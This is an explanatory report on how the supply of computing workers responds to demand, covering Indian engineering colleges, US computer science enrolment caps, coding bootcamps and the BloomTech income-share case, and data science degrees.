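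Khanna and Morales built a model of the Indian and American economies in which students consider their future pay. They compared actual migration from 1995 to 2010 with a scenario in which only half as many Indians moved on H-1B visas. In the model, the additional migration raised IT output in 2010 by 25% in India and 1% in the United States. It also reduced the number of American-born computer scientists by 3.89%, as some moved to other occupations. The average worker in both countries was slightly better off. India lost from the migration if people in the model could not change occupation, so the result depends heavily on how strongly students and workers respond to the prospect of a visa. The college records are the best evidence that they do respond.

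On this account, American visa policy helped create the foreign workforce that American students feared. Software grew from 2% of India's exports in 1995 to 26% around 2000, and in the mid-2000s India overtook the United States as the largest software exporter. India did not need to replace American developers to do this, and the number of American developers grew over the same period.

### Empty places in Indian colleges

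Indian engineering enrolment grew faster after 2007, when the domestic software industry was also booming, and colleges opened more places than students wanted. Careers360's *Engineering education reaching consolidation phase* reports that in 2016–17 India had 1.571 million undergraduate engineering places and filled 787,000 of them, about half. Over three years, 326 colleges had applied to close.

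Anil Sahasrabudhe, then chairman of India's technical education regulator, blamed exponential growth in the number of colleges, according to an India Today article on Magzter. New colleges needed his agency's approval, and in 2019–20 it approved 153 and closed 53.

A bad forecast of demand does not explain all the empty places. Experts who spoke to ThePrint, an Indian news site, mainly cited a lack of jobs and the appeal of other courses, but also high fees, outdated curricula and poor facilities. An official at the regulator said the empty places were often at private colleges in rural or remote areas. Such colleges can fail even when the country needs more engineers.

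Kumari (2026), in *135 AICTE-approved technical institutions closed in 2026-27*, reports 342 closures in three years, according to government figures. But enrolment at approved technical institutions rose by a third, from 2.21 million in 2023–24 to 2.96 million in 2025–26. Students seem to be leaving weak colleges for stronger ones or for different technical courses.

The regulator lets students at closing colleges finish their degrees, but many will then enter a hard job market. Times Higher Education's *Low demand blamed as India closes dozens of engineering schools* (2026) cites Azim Premji University research that puts unemployment among Indian graduates aged 25 or under at nearly 40%.

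## Computer science places at universities, 2010 to 2022

In 2016–17, American computer science departments were turning students away, while half of India's engineering places were empty. The American slump that followed the dot-com bust had ended about ten years earlier. Departments that award PhDs had an average of 398 computer science majors in 2001, 192 in 2006 and 721 in 2015, according to the National Academies' *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments* (2018). Of 119 universities that answered the Computing Research Association (CRA) survey in both 2009 and 2014, 63% had at least doubled their number of majors. The CRA found that the average number of majors per department rose by another 35% between 2015 and 2018.

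Students of other subjects wanted computing courses too. In one intermediate course at each responding department, the number of computer science majors rose by 148% between 2010 and 2015, and the number of students from other subjects by 248%. Only 45 of 190 PhD-granting departments and 20 of 715 other departments supplied these figures, and crowded departments probably had more reason to reply.

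A national survey that asks new students each autumn what they plan to study gave universities a good early indication of how many computing graduates to expect. Peaks and troughs in students' interest in computing come three to five years before those in computing degrees. From the 2015 answers, the National Academies committee expected the number of degrees to keep rising until at least spring 2020, unless universities limited how many students could major in computing. Degrees kept rising for longer than that. But the survey does not indicate how many of those graduates employers will hire.

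### Why universities did not hire enough staff

The number of majors grew much faster than the number of people teaching them.

| Average per PhD-granting department | 2006 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science majors | 192 | 721 |
| Tenured and tenure-track professors | 23 | 28 |
| Teaching-only staff | 4 | 6 |
| Majors per member of staff | 7 | 21 |

In the mid-2010s about 57% of new computing PhDs took jobs in industry, which usually paid more, and only about 11% went straight into tenure-track posts. In 2003, after the dot-com bust, 63% had taken tenure-track posts and 29% had gone into industry. Universities could therefore recruit easily when student numbers were falling but struggled when student numbers were rising, because the demand for programmers that drew students into computing also drew potential teachers out of universities.

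The committee estimated that in 2016 American universities had about 540 open tenure-track posts and about 340 recent PhDs took such posts. The gap is imprecise because the 340 excludes people recruited from abroad, from companies and from other subjects, and because the committee ignored retirements. The 340 also includes only people who accepted what universities were offering, so better pay or lighter teaching might have raised it. Training more PhDs would have taken years. The number of PhDs rose by 21% between 2009 and 2015, while the number of bachelor's degrees in computing rose by 74%.

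Universities also hesitated to create permanent posts for what might be a temporary boom. A professor hired at 35 may stay for thirty years. A department that hired enough permanent staff for its students in 2001 would have had half as many students five years later. Public universities had also lost state funding, and posts for computing often came at the expense of other subjects. In 2016, department heads at a group of universities with many Hispanic students reported that their budgets changed too slowly to keep up with growth, and that administrators might doubt it would last.

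This caution was reasonable in 2010 but harder to defend by 2015, because the average number of majors had been well above its dot-com peak since 2013 and new students' plans suggested further growth. Universities could also have hired more staff on fixed-term contracts, although industry was competing for them too.

Larger classes were the cheapest way to add places, but some colleges could do little to expand them. In winter 2017, 207 students wanted one of the 80 places in the introductory programming course at Union College, a small liberal arts college in New York State. The college turned away 127 students, up from 47 in 2013. Small classes were part of what it offered, so it could not simply move the course to a bigger room, as a large university might.

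### How departments rationed places

In a 2016 CRA survey, almost half of departments said they had limited enrolment in their most popular courses. Among PhD-granting departments, 45% had restricted advanced courses to computing majors and minors, and almost 30% had made it harder to enter or complete the major. Very few departments without PhD programmes had tightened their requirements for the major.

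Many departments expanded and restricted entry at the same time. The University of Maryland opened a $152 million computer science building in 2019 and hired more faculty and undergraduate teaching assistants, according to the Press Herald. The same year, it began to require minimum grades in introductory courses for entry to the major. It awarded 810 computer science degrees in 2021, more than any other American university except the University of California, Irvine.

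When one university limits enrolment, students can go to another instead. Some universities with many Hispanic students reported taking in students from neighbours that had capped enrolment. Similarly, other departments had admitted the petroleum engineering students whom two Texas universities tried to keep out. Caps at individual universities therefore reduce the national number of graduates by less than the number of students they exclude.

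### Do colleges respond to employers?

Employers often complain that colleges ignore the job market. Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues (2023), in *Skills, Majors, and Jobs*, tested this across nearly all subjects at 1,681 American four-year colleges. They started from about 153 million online job adverts posted between 2010 and 2017, and kept those that asked for a bachelor's degree. Nearly half of these did not name a subject, so the researchers trained a machine learning model to estimate which subjects would suit each job. They then used LinkedIn profiles to find out where each college's graduates lived, and calculated the demand for each subject at each college:

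demand = sum over cities of (share of the college's graduates in the city × adverts for the subject in the city)

If 60% of a college's graduates live in a city with 1,000 computing adverts and 40% in a city with 5,000, the college's demand figure is 2,600 adverts. A hiring boom in the second city therefore affects this college more than it affects a college whose graduates rarely move there.

The researchers compared five-year changes in demand with seven-year changes in degrees, so that students had time to respond:

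change in log(degrees) = β × change in log(demand) + national trend for the subject + error

Employers may also advertise more where colleges already produce more graduates, which would confuse cause and effect. To avoid this, the researchers used only the part of the change in demand predicted by each city's initial mix of industries and the national growth of those industries. This gave a β of about 1.3 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.76), so if demand at one college grew by 10% more than at another, its degrees in the subject grew by about 13% more. The response was generally larger when the researchers allowed more time for it.

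The result depends heavily on the correction, because without it the estimate was close to zero. One check supports the corrected figure. Before 2010, degrees were not already rising faster at the colleges with rising demand, as would be expected if those colleges had simply been growing anyway.

Selective and research-intensive universities hardly responded, and neither did the third of subjects that cost the most to teach, which includes nursing and most branches of engineering. Computing is cheaper to teach, and the researchers attribute part of the response they found in engineering and related subjects to it. The 114 colleges with detailed records seem to have grown mostly by using temporary and teaching-only staff and larger classes.

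The study compares colleges with each other within a subject, and its national trend accounts for any growth that all colleges shared. It could therefore find no response at research universities even while their computing departments boomed. Research universities send graduates all over the country, so their students have less reason to follow hiring in any particular city.

For the same reason, a β of 1.3 doesn't show that the country trained the right number of people. Degrees grew more slowly in subjects where job adverts grew faster, with a correlation of −0.40. Computer science degrees grew very quickly, although adverts for the subject grew less than average. Part of this may be an illusion, because technology companies were already advertising online in 2010 and other employers moved online later. Still, colleges can follow local differences in hiring while too many students nationally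 choose the same subject.

Community colleges, which mostly offer two-year degrees and shorter certificates, respond less. In *Do Postsecondary Training Programs Respond to Changes in the Labor Market?*, Grosz (2018) matched records from California's community colleges to census data on occupations between 1990 and 2010, using a similar correction based on national growth in each occupation. When an occupation's share of employment rose by one percentage point over a decade, its share of degrees and certificates rose by about 0.47 points, compared with the one point needed to keep pace. For example, health and nursing aides' share of employment rose by 0.7 points between 2000 and 2010. Grosz's estimate implies that this led to only about 200 more associate degrees a year in that field across California's community colleges, the largest college system in the country.

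Grosz also found that more students enrolled in growing fields, but he found no clear change in the number of course sections or teachers. His explanation is that students moved towards growing occupations and filled spare seats or larger classes, which can continue only until the seats run out. His data did not record how many seats each course had, so he could not tell which programmes were already full.

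The two estimates are hard to compare because one uses percentage changes in job adverts and the other uses shares of employment. But in both studies, students responded before colleges made lasting investments in teaching. Conzelmann and colleagues argue that policies aimed only at students, or only at colleges, may therefore disappoint. If every place in a subject is full, a government that encourages more students to study it will mainly increase the number of applicants who can't get a place.

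### Who missed out

Bleemer and Mehta's *College Major Restrictions and Student Stratification* (2024) reports that, at the 25 top-ranked American public universities, about half of the departments in five of the best-paid majors restricted entry to the major in 2002, and three-quarters did in 2019. The University of California's *UG major restrictions and student success* (2022) explains that these restrictions typically follow surges in student demand. Berkeley, for instance, raised the minimum grade average for its computer science major from 3.0 to 3.3 (out of 4) in 2015.

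Bleemer and Mehta followed about 500,000 students at four University of California campuses and examined 25 new grade requirements for entering majors in various subjects. They compared each restricted department with others on the same campus and in similar fields, before and after the change. Enrolment in the restricted majors stopped growing and settled 10% to 20% below its peak. The combined share of Black, Hispanic and Native American students in those majors fell from 13% to about 10%. Students from poorer neighbourhoods also became less likely to get in.

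The excluded students had SAT scores at least 200 points (out of 2,400) below the average in the major, and many came from high schools with fewer advanced courses. A first-year grade requirement therefore partly measures what a student's high school taught. Katherine Newman, then provost of the University of Massachusetts, described a similar problem at its Amherst campus, where many students who won computer science places had already taken several computing courses.

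Departments defend these limits by saying that they lack the staff to teach everyone, or that weaker students would fail. There is little evidence that the limits benefit students. Bleemer and Mehta found that they selected students who were good at everything rather than those with a particular gift for the subject. Pay for graduates of the restricted majors rose by about 5%, but mostly because the majors admitted different students. If overcrowding had been holding students back, those who stayed should have gained when it eased. The estimates show no clear gain, though they are too imprecise to rule out a modest one.

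The effect on the pay of excluded students is less certain. In the 2024 study, students who had probably wanted a restricted major ended up, on average, in subjects that paid about as well, but Black, Hispanic and Native American students did worse than others. Bleemer and Mehta estimated each student's chance of choosing the restricted major from their first-term courses. Among students with a one-in-five chance, the restriction moved these minority students into subjects that paid about 2% less, relative to the subjects other students moved into. These figures use national average pay for each major, not the students' own earnings.

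An earlier study, *Will Studying Economics Make You Rich?* (Bleemer and Mehta, 2022), did use students' own earnings and found a much larger loss. It looked at a university where students generally needed an average grade of 2.8 to major in economics. Students just above and just below that line are very similar, as Bleemer explained on an American Economic Association podcast, so a gap in their later pay probably comes from the major itself. Early in their careers, those who just got in earned $22,000 (46%) more a year than they would have in their second-choice subject. About half of the gain came from working in better-paid industries.

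Neither study estimates how much students lose by missing out on computer science in particular. The economics result suggests the loss could be large, but a student refused a computing place in 2020 may have lost much less, because the job market had changed by the time they would have graduated.

### Large classes, late arrival

The largest computing classes entered university around 2020 to 2022 and began to graduate after employers cut hiring in 2022. These classes earned the record number of degrees reported in the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey.

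Universities were also late to add capacity. The first students to spend all four years in Maryland's new building graduated in 2023. By spring 2026, after universities had had more than a decade to add staff and space, enrollment was falling in almost all of the most popular computing majors, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer science enrollment is cooling*.

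## Coding bootcamps, 2012 to 2026

The first coding bootcamps opened in 2012, while universities were limiting places in computer science. These private companies promised to turn beginners into junior web developers within months. If they succeeded, students would no longer have to guess what employers would want four or five years later.

### Short courses tied to current hiring

Bootcamps typically last 12 to 24 weeks, teach through projects and adapt their syllabus to what employers are asking for, according to the World Bank report *Coding Bootcamps for Youth Employment* (Mulas, Paradi-Guilford and colleagues). The syllabus is narrow. Eggleston's *2020 Coding Bootcamp Market Size Study* found that half of web development courses mainly taught one programming language, JavaScript.

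Students paid tuition up front, in instalments or with a loan. In 2020, 23 of the 97 schools in Eggleston's survey also offered income-share agreements, under which a student pays a share of later earnings instead. Employers paid for about half of the training. The schools expected 25,162 people to complete courses for corporate clients that year and 24,975 to graduate from their ordinary courses.

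| Year | Graduates | Average tuition | Average length | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2,178 | | | Course Report |
| 2014 | 6,740 | $9,900 | 10.4 weeks | Course Report |
| 2016 | 15,077 | | | Course Report |
| 2018 | 15,429 | | | Course Report |
| 2019 | 18,027 | | | Course Report |
| 2020 | 24,975 (projected) | $14,142 | 17.3 weeks | Course Report |
| 2022 | 58,756 | | | Career Karma |
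| 2023 | 65,909 | | | Career Karma |
| 2024 | about 69,000 (projected) | $13,274 | | Career Karma |

Both companies help students find bootcamps, so they gain when the industry looks healthy. Their counts are not comparable. Eggleston's company, Course Report, asked schools for their numbers and included only full-time programming courses in the United States and Canada. Career Karma (2024) counted LinkedIn profiles for 128 schools, some of them abroad. Career Karma's growth rates imply a rise of only about 35% between 2020 and 2022, so most of the jump in the table comes from the change in method.

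The industry also forecast its own graduate numbers poorly. The *2014 Programming Bootcamp Survey* (Eggleston and Jones, 2014) forecast 5,987 graduates that year, which was 11% too low. The schools' forecast for 2019 was 23,043, which was 28% too high, even though most of those students would have needed only a few months to graduate.

### Did short courses remove the training lag?

The argument for bootcamps was that someone who saw plenty of job adverts in January could be applying for similar jobs by the summer. Freeman's cobweb model supports this up to a point. If the course in the engineering example lasted six months and the other numbers stayed the same, pay would change direction eight times in four years, and the gap would shrink from 20% to about 3%.

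In practice the delay was longer than the course, because graduates also needed time to find work. Schools often measured graduates' success after six months or a year. The average course also grew by two-thirds between 2014 and 2020, and some took six to nine months. Even so, a delay of about a year is much shorter than the delay for a degree.

Bootcamps were slow to respond to the hiring slump of 2022. Software job postings on Indeed peaked early that year, according to Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*. If students had followed the market with a delay of a few months, the number of bootcamp graduates should have been falling by 2023, but Career Karma's count rose by 12% that year. Another 34,588 people graduated in the first half of 2024, slightly more than half of the 2023 total.

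So supply was still growing two years after the peak in postings. Some of the growth was abroad or in subjects other than programming, and some people probably enrolled because they had just lost a job. But students may also have been slow to notice the slump, since the placement rates schools advertised were for earlier classes.

Bootcamp students also have a full career ahead of them after a short course. A student who learns one set of web tools in four months runs the same risk of outdated skills as the French technology workers of the dot-com boom, with less general knowledge to fall back on than a computer science graduate.

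### How a school gets a 90% placement rate

Mulas and colleagues cite placement rates of 60% to 100% for bootcamps. Fortune (2023) reported that many bootcamps boasted of placing more than 90% of "job-eligible" graduates within a year. In a Course Report survey of more than 3,000 graduates, 79% were employed after the course, and earnings rose by 56% on average.

A school has a lot of freedom in calculating its job placement rate. It can leave out students who dropped out, graduates who didn't reply, and graduates it considers not to be looking hard enough. It can count any paid job, including part-time work or a job at the bootcamp itself. Career Karma found that some bootcamps, such as Springboard and Le Wagon, were among the main employers of bootcamp graduates, often hiring them as instructors.

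Suppose 100 people start a course and 75 finish. The school classes 60 of them as job-eligible, and 54 of those have some kind of paid job within a year. Forty-two of the 54 work as programmers, and 30 of these found their programming job within six months. Nobody else in the class becomes a programmer.

| What the school counts | Calculation | Placement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any job within a year, among job-eligible graduates | 54 of 60 | 90% |
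| Programming job within a year, among everyone who finished | 42 of 75 | 56% |
| Programming job within six months, among everyone who started | 30 of 100 | 30% |

All three rates are accurate, but a person deciding whether to enrol needs something close to the last one, because they can't know in advance whether they will finish.

Americas Quarterly reports that more than 80% of students at Laboratoria, a Latin American bootcamp for women, finish the course, and that nearly the same percentage get a relevant job within six months. The second figure could be a share of all students or only of those who finish. In the latter case, only about 64% of the women who start get such a job.

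Even a strict placement rate doesn't show what the course added, because some students would have found similar work without it. Measuring the course's effect requires a comparison group.

### What the trials found

Julian Aramburu, Ana Goicoechea and Ahmed Mobarak ran the largest randomised trial of a bootcamp, in Buenos Aires and Bogotá. More women applied than the course could take, so the researchers assigned offers at random by computer. According to Aramburu's registry entry for the trial, *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment* (2020), the researchers offered 402 of the 803 eligible applicants a place with a scholarship covering 60% to 80% of the tuition. The part-time course took 170 hours over four months. It taught basic programming and offered optional training in communication and teamwork, as well as help with job applications. The researchers also paired 192 of the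 women with another scholarship holder to encourage them to work together.

Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak (2021), in *Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment*, found that a coding bootcamp for women improved participants' coding skills and made them more likely to find a job in technology. They had planned to measure skills with an exam with questions like those in interviews for entry-level technology jobs. Technology jobs were more likely than others to offer flexible hours and home working, and the women in them were more satisfied. The bootcamp also made participants more resilient to the downturn in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

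Offers were assigned at random, so differences in motivation can't easily explain these results. But the results cover only a short period after the course, in the job market of 2019 and early 2020. The women also had most of their tuition paid for them, so they did not face the same choice as a student paying full price. Aramburu registered the trial in March 2020, almost three months after the courses ended, which protects less against choosing outcomes to suit the data than registering it in advance would have.

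An earlier trial in Medellín, Colombia, found no clear effect. In 2016 the World Bank and the city subsidised a 12-week course for people aged 18 to 28, most of them from poorer neighbourhoods. Mulas and colleagues compared 120 people who took part with 161 who did not. Six to nine months after the course, employment was 0.5 percentage points higher in the trained group. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points lower to 11 points higher, so the researchers could easily have missed a useful gain.

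The Medellín trial had other problems too. After 140 people turned down their offers, the organisers replaced them with people from the comparison group, so those who trained may have been unusually motivated or had unusually few alternatives. The report prints identical estimates for starting a business and for getting a high-quality job, so at least one set is almost certainly wrong. Thieves also robbed several students at the training centres in the first weeks of the course. The larger trial gives better reason to think that a well-run course can help, though the two trials do not really contradict each other.

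Most American evidence comes from LaunchCode, a non-profit that trains people for free. Its main programme has 20 weeks of evening classes, followed by a paid apprenticeship of 12 to 52 weeks with a local employer. *Does Course Structure Increase STEM Employment for Women and Underrepresented Minorities* (Chun, Mei and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier research that followed applicants through payroll records from the credit agency Equifax. Applicants whom LaunchCode accepted later earned more, mainly because of the apprenticeship. Income rose nearly twice as much for people who completed an apprenticeship as for people who completed only the course.

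Chun and colleagues then compared LaunchCode's programmes with each other. Students on a full-time version with coaches were roughly five times as likely to complete the course as similar students on the evening version. They also estimated the effect of admission on employment, using entrance test scores to separate it from the effects of applicants' other characteristics. This works only if the scores affect employment solely through admission, but a problem-solving test may also predict whom employers would hire anyway. Their measure of technical employment is also rough, because it counts everyone employed in professional, scientific and technical services, which includes law firm staff but excludes programmers at banks.

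There seems to be no randomised trial of the commercial American bootcamps that charged $10,000 or more. Chun and colleagues report that most studies of bootcamps are descriptive and that few examine earnings and employment rigorously. Trials of other job training exist, but they can't show whether these bootcamps were worth their price.

### Income-share agreements and BloomTech

Income-share agreements seemed to make up for the lack of evidence, because students would not need to trust a school's statistics if it earned money only when its graduates did. BloomTech, which opened in 2017 as Lambda School, used this argument to recruit people with little money, including food and retail workers. Its students could not get federal student aid, and Congress approved grants for some short courses only in 2025, too late to help them.

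The *Consent Order* (2024) from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, sets out the terms of the agreement. Graduates who earned more than $50,000 a year in a related job paid 17% of their pre-tax income each month until they had made 24 payments or paid $30,000. The agreement ended after five years even if they had reached neither limit. A graduate earning $60,000 would pay $850 a month, or $20,400 in total, which was close to the upfront price of $20,000. One earning $90,000 would reach the $30,000 limit. A graduate who never found a qualifying job would pay nothing, so the contract partly insured students against the cost of a wrong forecast.

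But a single missed payment put the student in default and made the full $30,000 due. BloomTech also passed on much of its own risk by selling many of the contracts to investors, typically for $7,000 to $10,000 each, soon after students signed them. These sales brought in far more money than repayments on the contracts it kept. BloomTech had calculated that it could profit by enrolling more students each month, even if fewer than half got qualifying jobs.

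Lambda School, later renamed BloomTech, advertised that 86% of its students found jobs within six months, and from 2019 it gave rates of at least 71%. It privately told investors the rate was closer to 50%. For 2020 graduates, the rate was about 30% in the first half of 2021. The chief executive, Austen Allred, announced a 100% rate for one group of students and later admitted privately that the group had one member.

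The price of the contracts was a better guide than the adverts. Students who completed their payments paid about $24,000 on average. An investor who bought contracts at $7,000 to $10,000 would recover the price, before interest, if 29% to 42% of students paid in full and the rest paid nothing. An investor who believed the 86% rate should have been willing to pay much more. This comparison is rough because it ignores partial payments and students who dropped out.

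BloomTech also advertised that companies such as Google and Amazon would hire its graduates, but the CFPB found that large companies rarely did. Few bootcamp graduates anywhere got such jobs. *2023 Bootcamp Market Report* (Juberg, 2023) lists Amazon, Accenture and JPMorgan Chase as the three largest employers of bootcamp graduates in 2021 and 2022. Together they hired 2,296 graduates, equal to about 2% of the people who, by Career Karma's figures, graduated in those two years.

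In April 2024 the CFPB permanently banned BloomTech from consumer lending and banned Allred from student lending for ten years. Neither admitted nor denied the findings. BloomTech had signed more than 11,000 income share agreements. The CFPB cancelled some and removed the finance charge from others, but only where BloomTech still owned them. It reduced the company's penalty from $5 million to $64,235 because BloomTech could not afford more, and Allred paid $100,000.

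The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's fine against a coding bootcamp was at least its third action over income-share agreements, according to *CFPB's Expanding Scope Evident In Coding Bootcamp Fine* (McElroy and Sherman, 2024). The share of bootcamps offering these agreements fell from 23% in Career Karma's survey published in 2023 to 5% in the one published in 2024.

### Closures, interest rates and AI

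Some bootcamps had closed even in good years, and Eggleston's 2020 study lists eight that had closed or merged. In 2023 and 2024, better-known schools also closed or merged, including Kenzie Academy, Code Fellows, Rithm School, Momentum and Codeup. The education company 2U, whose subsidiary Trilogy ran bootcamps with universities, announced that it would move to shorter and cheaper courses.

Higher interest rates, fewer junior jobs and AI coding tools arrived close together, so their separate effects are hard to measure, although their timing differs. The Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023. This made expansion more expensive for technology companies and lowered the value of income-share agreements. For example, if a student repays $24,000 an average of two years after an investor buys the contract, raising the investor's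 required return from 10% to 15% lowers the contract's value by about 9%. If the share of students who repay falls from 50% to 30%, the value falls by 40%. For schools that relied on these contracts, the job market therefore mattered much more than the direct effect of interest rates.

Job postings peaked in early 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI tools did not start the hiring slump. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring surge are more likely causes.

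AI probably had more effect on what happened next. American software job listings had risen 15% by October 2026, mostly for senior and AI-related jobs, while employment of young developers had fallen 20%, according to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026). If high interest rates were still the main problem, demand for senior developers should be weak too. Employers can now use AI for much of the basic web code that bootcamps taught people to write. They can also choose from experienced developers who have lost their jobs and from record numbers of computing graduates, about 7.1% of whom were unemployed in the analysis by Hollingsworth and Forster. Either AI or this competition would hurt bootcamp graduates, and nobody has measured the two effects on them separately.

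BloomTech's problems began earlier. In 2018 its staff wrote that it was "unable to place students at scale", and its 30% placement rate dates from early 2021, when companies were hiring quickly.

In 2026, some of the remaining programmes were changing what they taught. MATR's *Teaching kids to code used to be a path to good jobs* (2026) reports that Launchpad Philly, which trains high school students and recent graduates in Philadelphia, added AI and project management and offered paid work. Its students still struggled as entry-level jobs became scarcer. A short course can change its syllabus within months, which a university degree rarely can, but a new syllabus doesn't create entry-level jobs.

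### Who paid

Students paid most of the cost. Average tuition in 2020 was $14,142, and someone who gave up a full-time job at $15 an hour for 17 weeks would also lose about $10,000 in wages. The total is much less than the cost of an unsuccessful four-year degree, but the student leaves without a qualification that employers in other fields recognise. BloomTech's students were badly placed to absorb the loss, since nearly half had no degree or professional qualification when they enrolled.

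Investors in income-share agreements took some of the losses. At a 30% placement rate, a contract would bring in about $7,200 on average, less than the $10,000 some investors paid. But BloomTech's contracts omitted a federally required notice that lets borrowers raise complaints against the school with whoever buys the debt. That made it harder for students the school had misled to resist an investor's demand for payment.

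Universities lent their names to many bootcamps, and one company, Fullstack Academy, had more than 100 academic partnerships by 2024. Butrymowicz (2026) reports in *A university-branded boot camp promised tech jobs. It delivered only debt* that a cybersecurity programme backed by respected colleges shut down abruptly. The colleges' names made the course look safer than it was, and the students were left with debt.

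## Data science degrees, 2011 to 2026

In May 2011, the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, published *Big Data*. McKinsey predicted that by 2018 the United States could be short of 140,000 to 190,000 people with "deep analytical skills", meaning people who analyse data for a living and have advanced training in statistics or machine learning (building programs that learn from examples). It also expected a shortage of 1.5 million managers and analysts who could use such analysis to make decisions. Employers were starting to call the first group data scientists, and universities soon offered data science degrees.

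### How McKinsey estimated the shortage

McKinsey started with about 150,000 people who did this kind of work in 2008. It added 180,000 new graduates over ten years and subtracted a net 30,000 for people leaving the field, after allowing for immigrants and for unemployed specialists who found work again. It put demand in 2018 at 440,000 to 490,000. The shortage was the difference:

shortage = demand − (150,000 + 180,000 − 30,000) = demand − 300,000

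A modest error in estimated demand greatly changes the projected shortage. At the middle of McKinsey's range, demand is 465,000 and the shortage is 165,000. If companies wanted 20% fewer people, the shortage would be 72,000. If they wanted 36% fewer, there would be no shortage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has usually missed by 20% to 30% on average when projecting individual occupations over a decade, so a 20% error would have been ordinary.

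McKinsey also defined demand as the number of people companies would need to take advantage of their data, rather than the number they would hire at a given salary. Its supply estimate allowed for only about 18,000 graduates a year, although a widely reported shortage was likely to attract more students.

### What happened by 2018

Wage growth gives the forecast some support. Education Week (2016) reported that data scientists' average wages rose by about 16% between 2012 and 2014, while wages overall rose by 2%. Blank and Stigler looked for a similar relative rise among engineers in the 1950s and did not find one. The World Economic Forum's *Data Science in the New Economy* (2019) also described a shortage of data science skills, with companies and universities competing for the same people.

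The government had no count of data scientists in 2018, the target year of McKinsey's forecast. In May of that year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics divided computer and mathematical work into 17 occupations, and data scientist was not one of them. McKinsey had used nine existing occupations as a stand-in, including statisticians, of whom the bureau counted only 39,920 that month. Pay suggests that McKinsey was right about a shortage in the early years, but nobody can say whether 2018 ended with 190,000 people too few or 20,000.

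In 2016 McKinsey issued a larger forecast, covered by Education Week, that the United States could be short of as many as 250,000 data scientists by 2024, with demand growing by perhaps 12% a year. Bain's *Solving the New Equation for Advanced Analytics Talent*, which looked ahead from 2018, instead predicted American shortages of data engineers and data architects and "a possible oversupply of data scientists". Bain added that most of the available specialists had recently graduated, while people experienced enough to lead teams were scarce. New degrees could not ease the shortage of experienced people for years.

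Some of the other evidence from this period was weak. BHEF's *Investing in America's Data Science and Analytics Talent*, from a forum of business and university leaders, compared the 69% of employers who said they would prefer candidates with data skills by 2021 with the 23% of educators who thought all their graduates would have them. But an employer can prefer an accountant who knows statistics without needing every history graduate to know it too. The survey also included only 63 employers.

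### An occupation with no category

BLS has trouble forecasting a new occupation because it works from staffing patterns, each occupation's share of an industry's workers. Until an occupation has its own category, BLS has no share to measure and no trend to extend. Data scientists were also hard to distinguish from workers in related occupations. Some had been statisticians or business analysts the year before, others were software engineers, and an employer could report any of them under the older title.

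Federal agencies classify jobs with the Standard Occupational Classification, which gave data scientists their own code in its 2018 revision. Figures using the new code took several more years, because each annual estimate combines six rounds of survey data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics planned to use four rounds with the old codes and two with the new for May 2019, and the reverse for May 2020. The first estimates based only on the new codes were for May 2021 and came out in 2022, eleven years after McKinsey's forecast and four years after the year it covered.

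The table gives results from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) survey. The 2020 and 2023 figures come directly from the BLS. For 2025, the median wage comes from *National Wages* on O*NET OnLine, a government careers site, and the number of jobs comes from WageDex, which republishes BLS data.

| Survey | Category | Jobs | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | None | | |
| May 2020 | Data scientists together with "all other" mathematical occupations | 59,680 | $98,230 |
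| May 2023 | Data scientists | 192,710 | $108,020 |
| May 2025 | Data scientists | 262,440 | $120,230 |

The figure for the occupation more than triples in the three years between the second and third rows, but much of that rise may be an effect of the changeover. A third of the data behind the 2020 figure came from rounds in which employers' data scientists were still counted under other headings.

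The category also covers different occupations from McKinsey's. O*NET OnLine's *Data Scientists* includes business intelligence analysts and clinical data managers, many of whom probably lack the advanced training McKinsey had in mind. The BLS definition excludes statisticians, whom McKinsey included.

### Master's degrees, then majors

Universities responded first with master's degrees. These suited an uncertain market, because a student who already had a degree in mathematics or computing could finish in a year or two, and the university could draw on courses it already taught. North Carolina State University opened its analytics master's in 2007, before McKinsey's forecast. It later quoted the forecast to promote the degree, which its *Analytics Talent Shortage* presents as a direct answer to the shortage. Lingnan University's *Increasing demand for data scientists, data analysts & business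 analysts* used McKinsey's estimate of a shortage of 250,000 data scientists in the United States to interest students in Hong Kong, although the estimate did not show how many data scientists employers there would hire.

Undergraduate majors followed, and they were hard to count for the same reason as the jobs. Colleges report their students to the federal government by subject code, and data science and data analytics had no codes until 2020. In *The hottest college major hit a wall. What happened?*, Ovide and Van Dam (2026) found that the two majors together had a few hundred students in 2020 and more than 35,000 in fall 2025.

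Part of that growth is relabelling. If a statistics department moves the 200 students on its data science track to the new code, the national total rises by 200, although none of them has changed what they study. The share of the 35,000 that arose this way is unknown. The true growth must still be large, because colleges have been opening new data science majors, but it is certainly less than the hundredfold increase in the raw figures.

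Ovide and Van Dam suggest that some students who would once have majored in computer science are now counted under these newer majors. That can explain only part of the recent fall in computer science enrollment, which dropped by about 54,000 undergraduates in a single year, more than the two new majors had gained in five years.

Master's students probably still outnumber undergraduates. The National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) puts total enrolment in data science and data analytics at nearly 80,000 in fall 2025. If the 35,000 are all undergraduates, as seems likely, the other 45,000 or so are graduate students.

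### The work behind the title

Data scientists do more than build machine learning models, and many work outside technology companies, so the job may differ from what some students pictured. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Scientists* also lists finding data, cleaning it so software can read it, making charts and advising managers. In 2024, 11% of data scientists worked for computer systems design companies, 10% for insurers and related firms, and another 10% in the head offices of companies in other industries. Median pay was about $128,000 in computer systems design and $109,000 at insurers.

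As employers hired more of these people, they divided the work. Data analysts answer business questions with existing data, usually through reports and charts. Data engineers build the systems that collect, store and move the data. Machine-learning engineers turn a model into software that runs reliably for customers, which is closer to software development than to statistics. Official statistics also lag behind this split, because the 2018 classification has no separate code for either kind of engineer.

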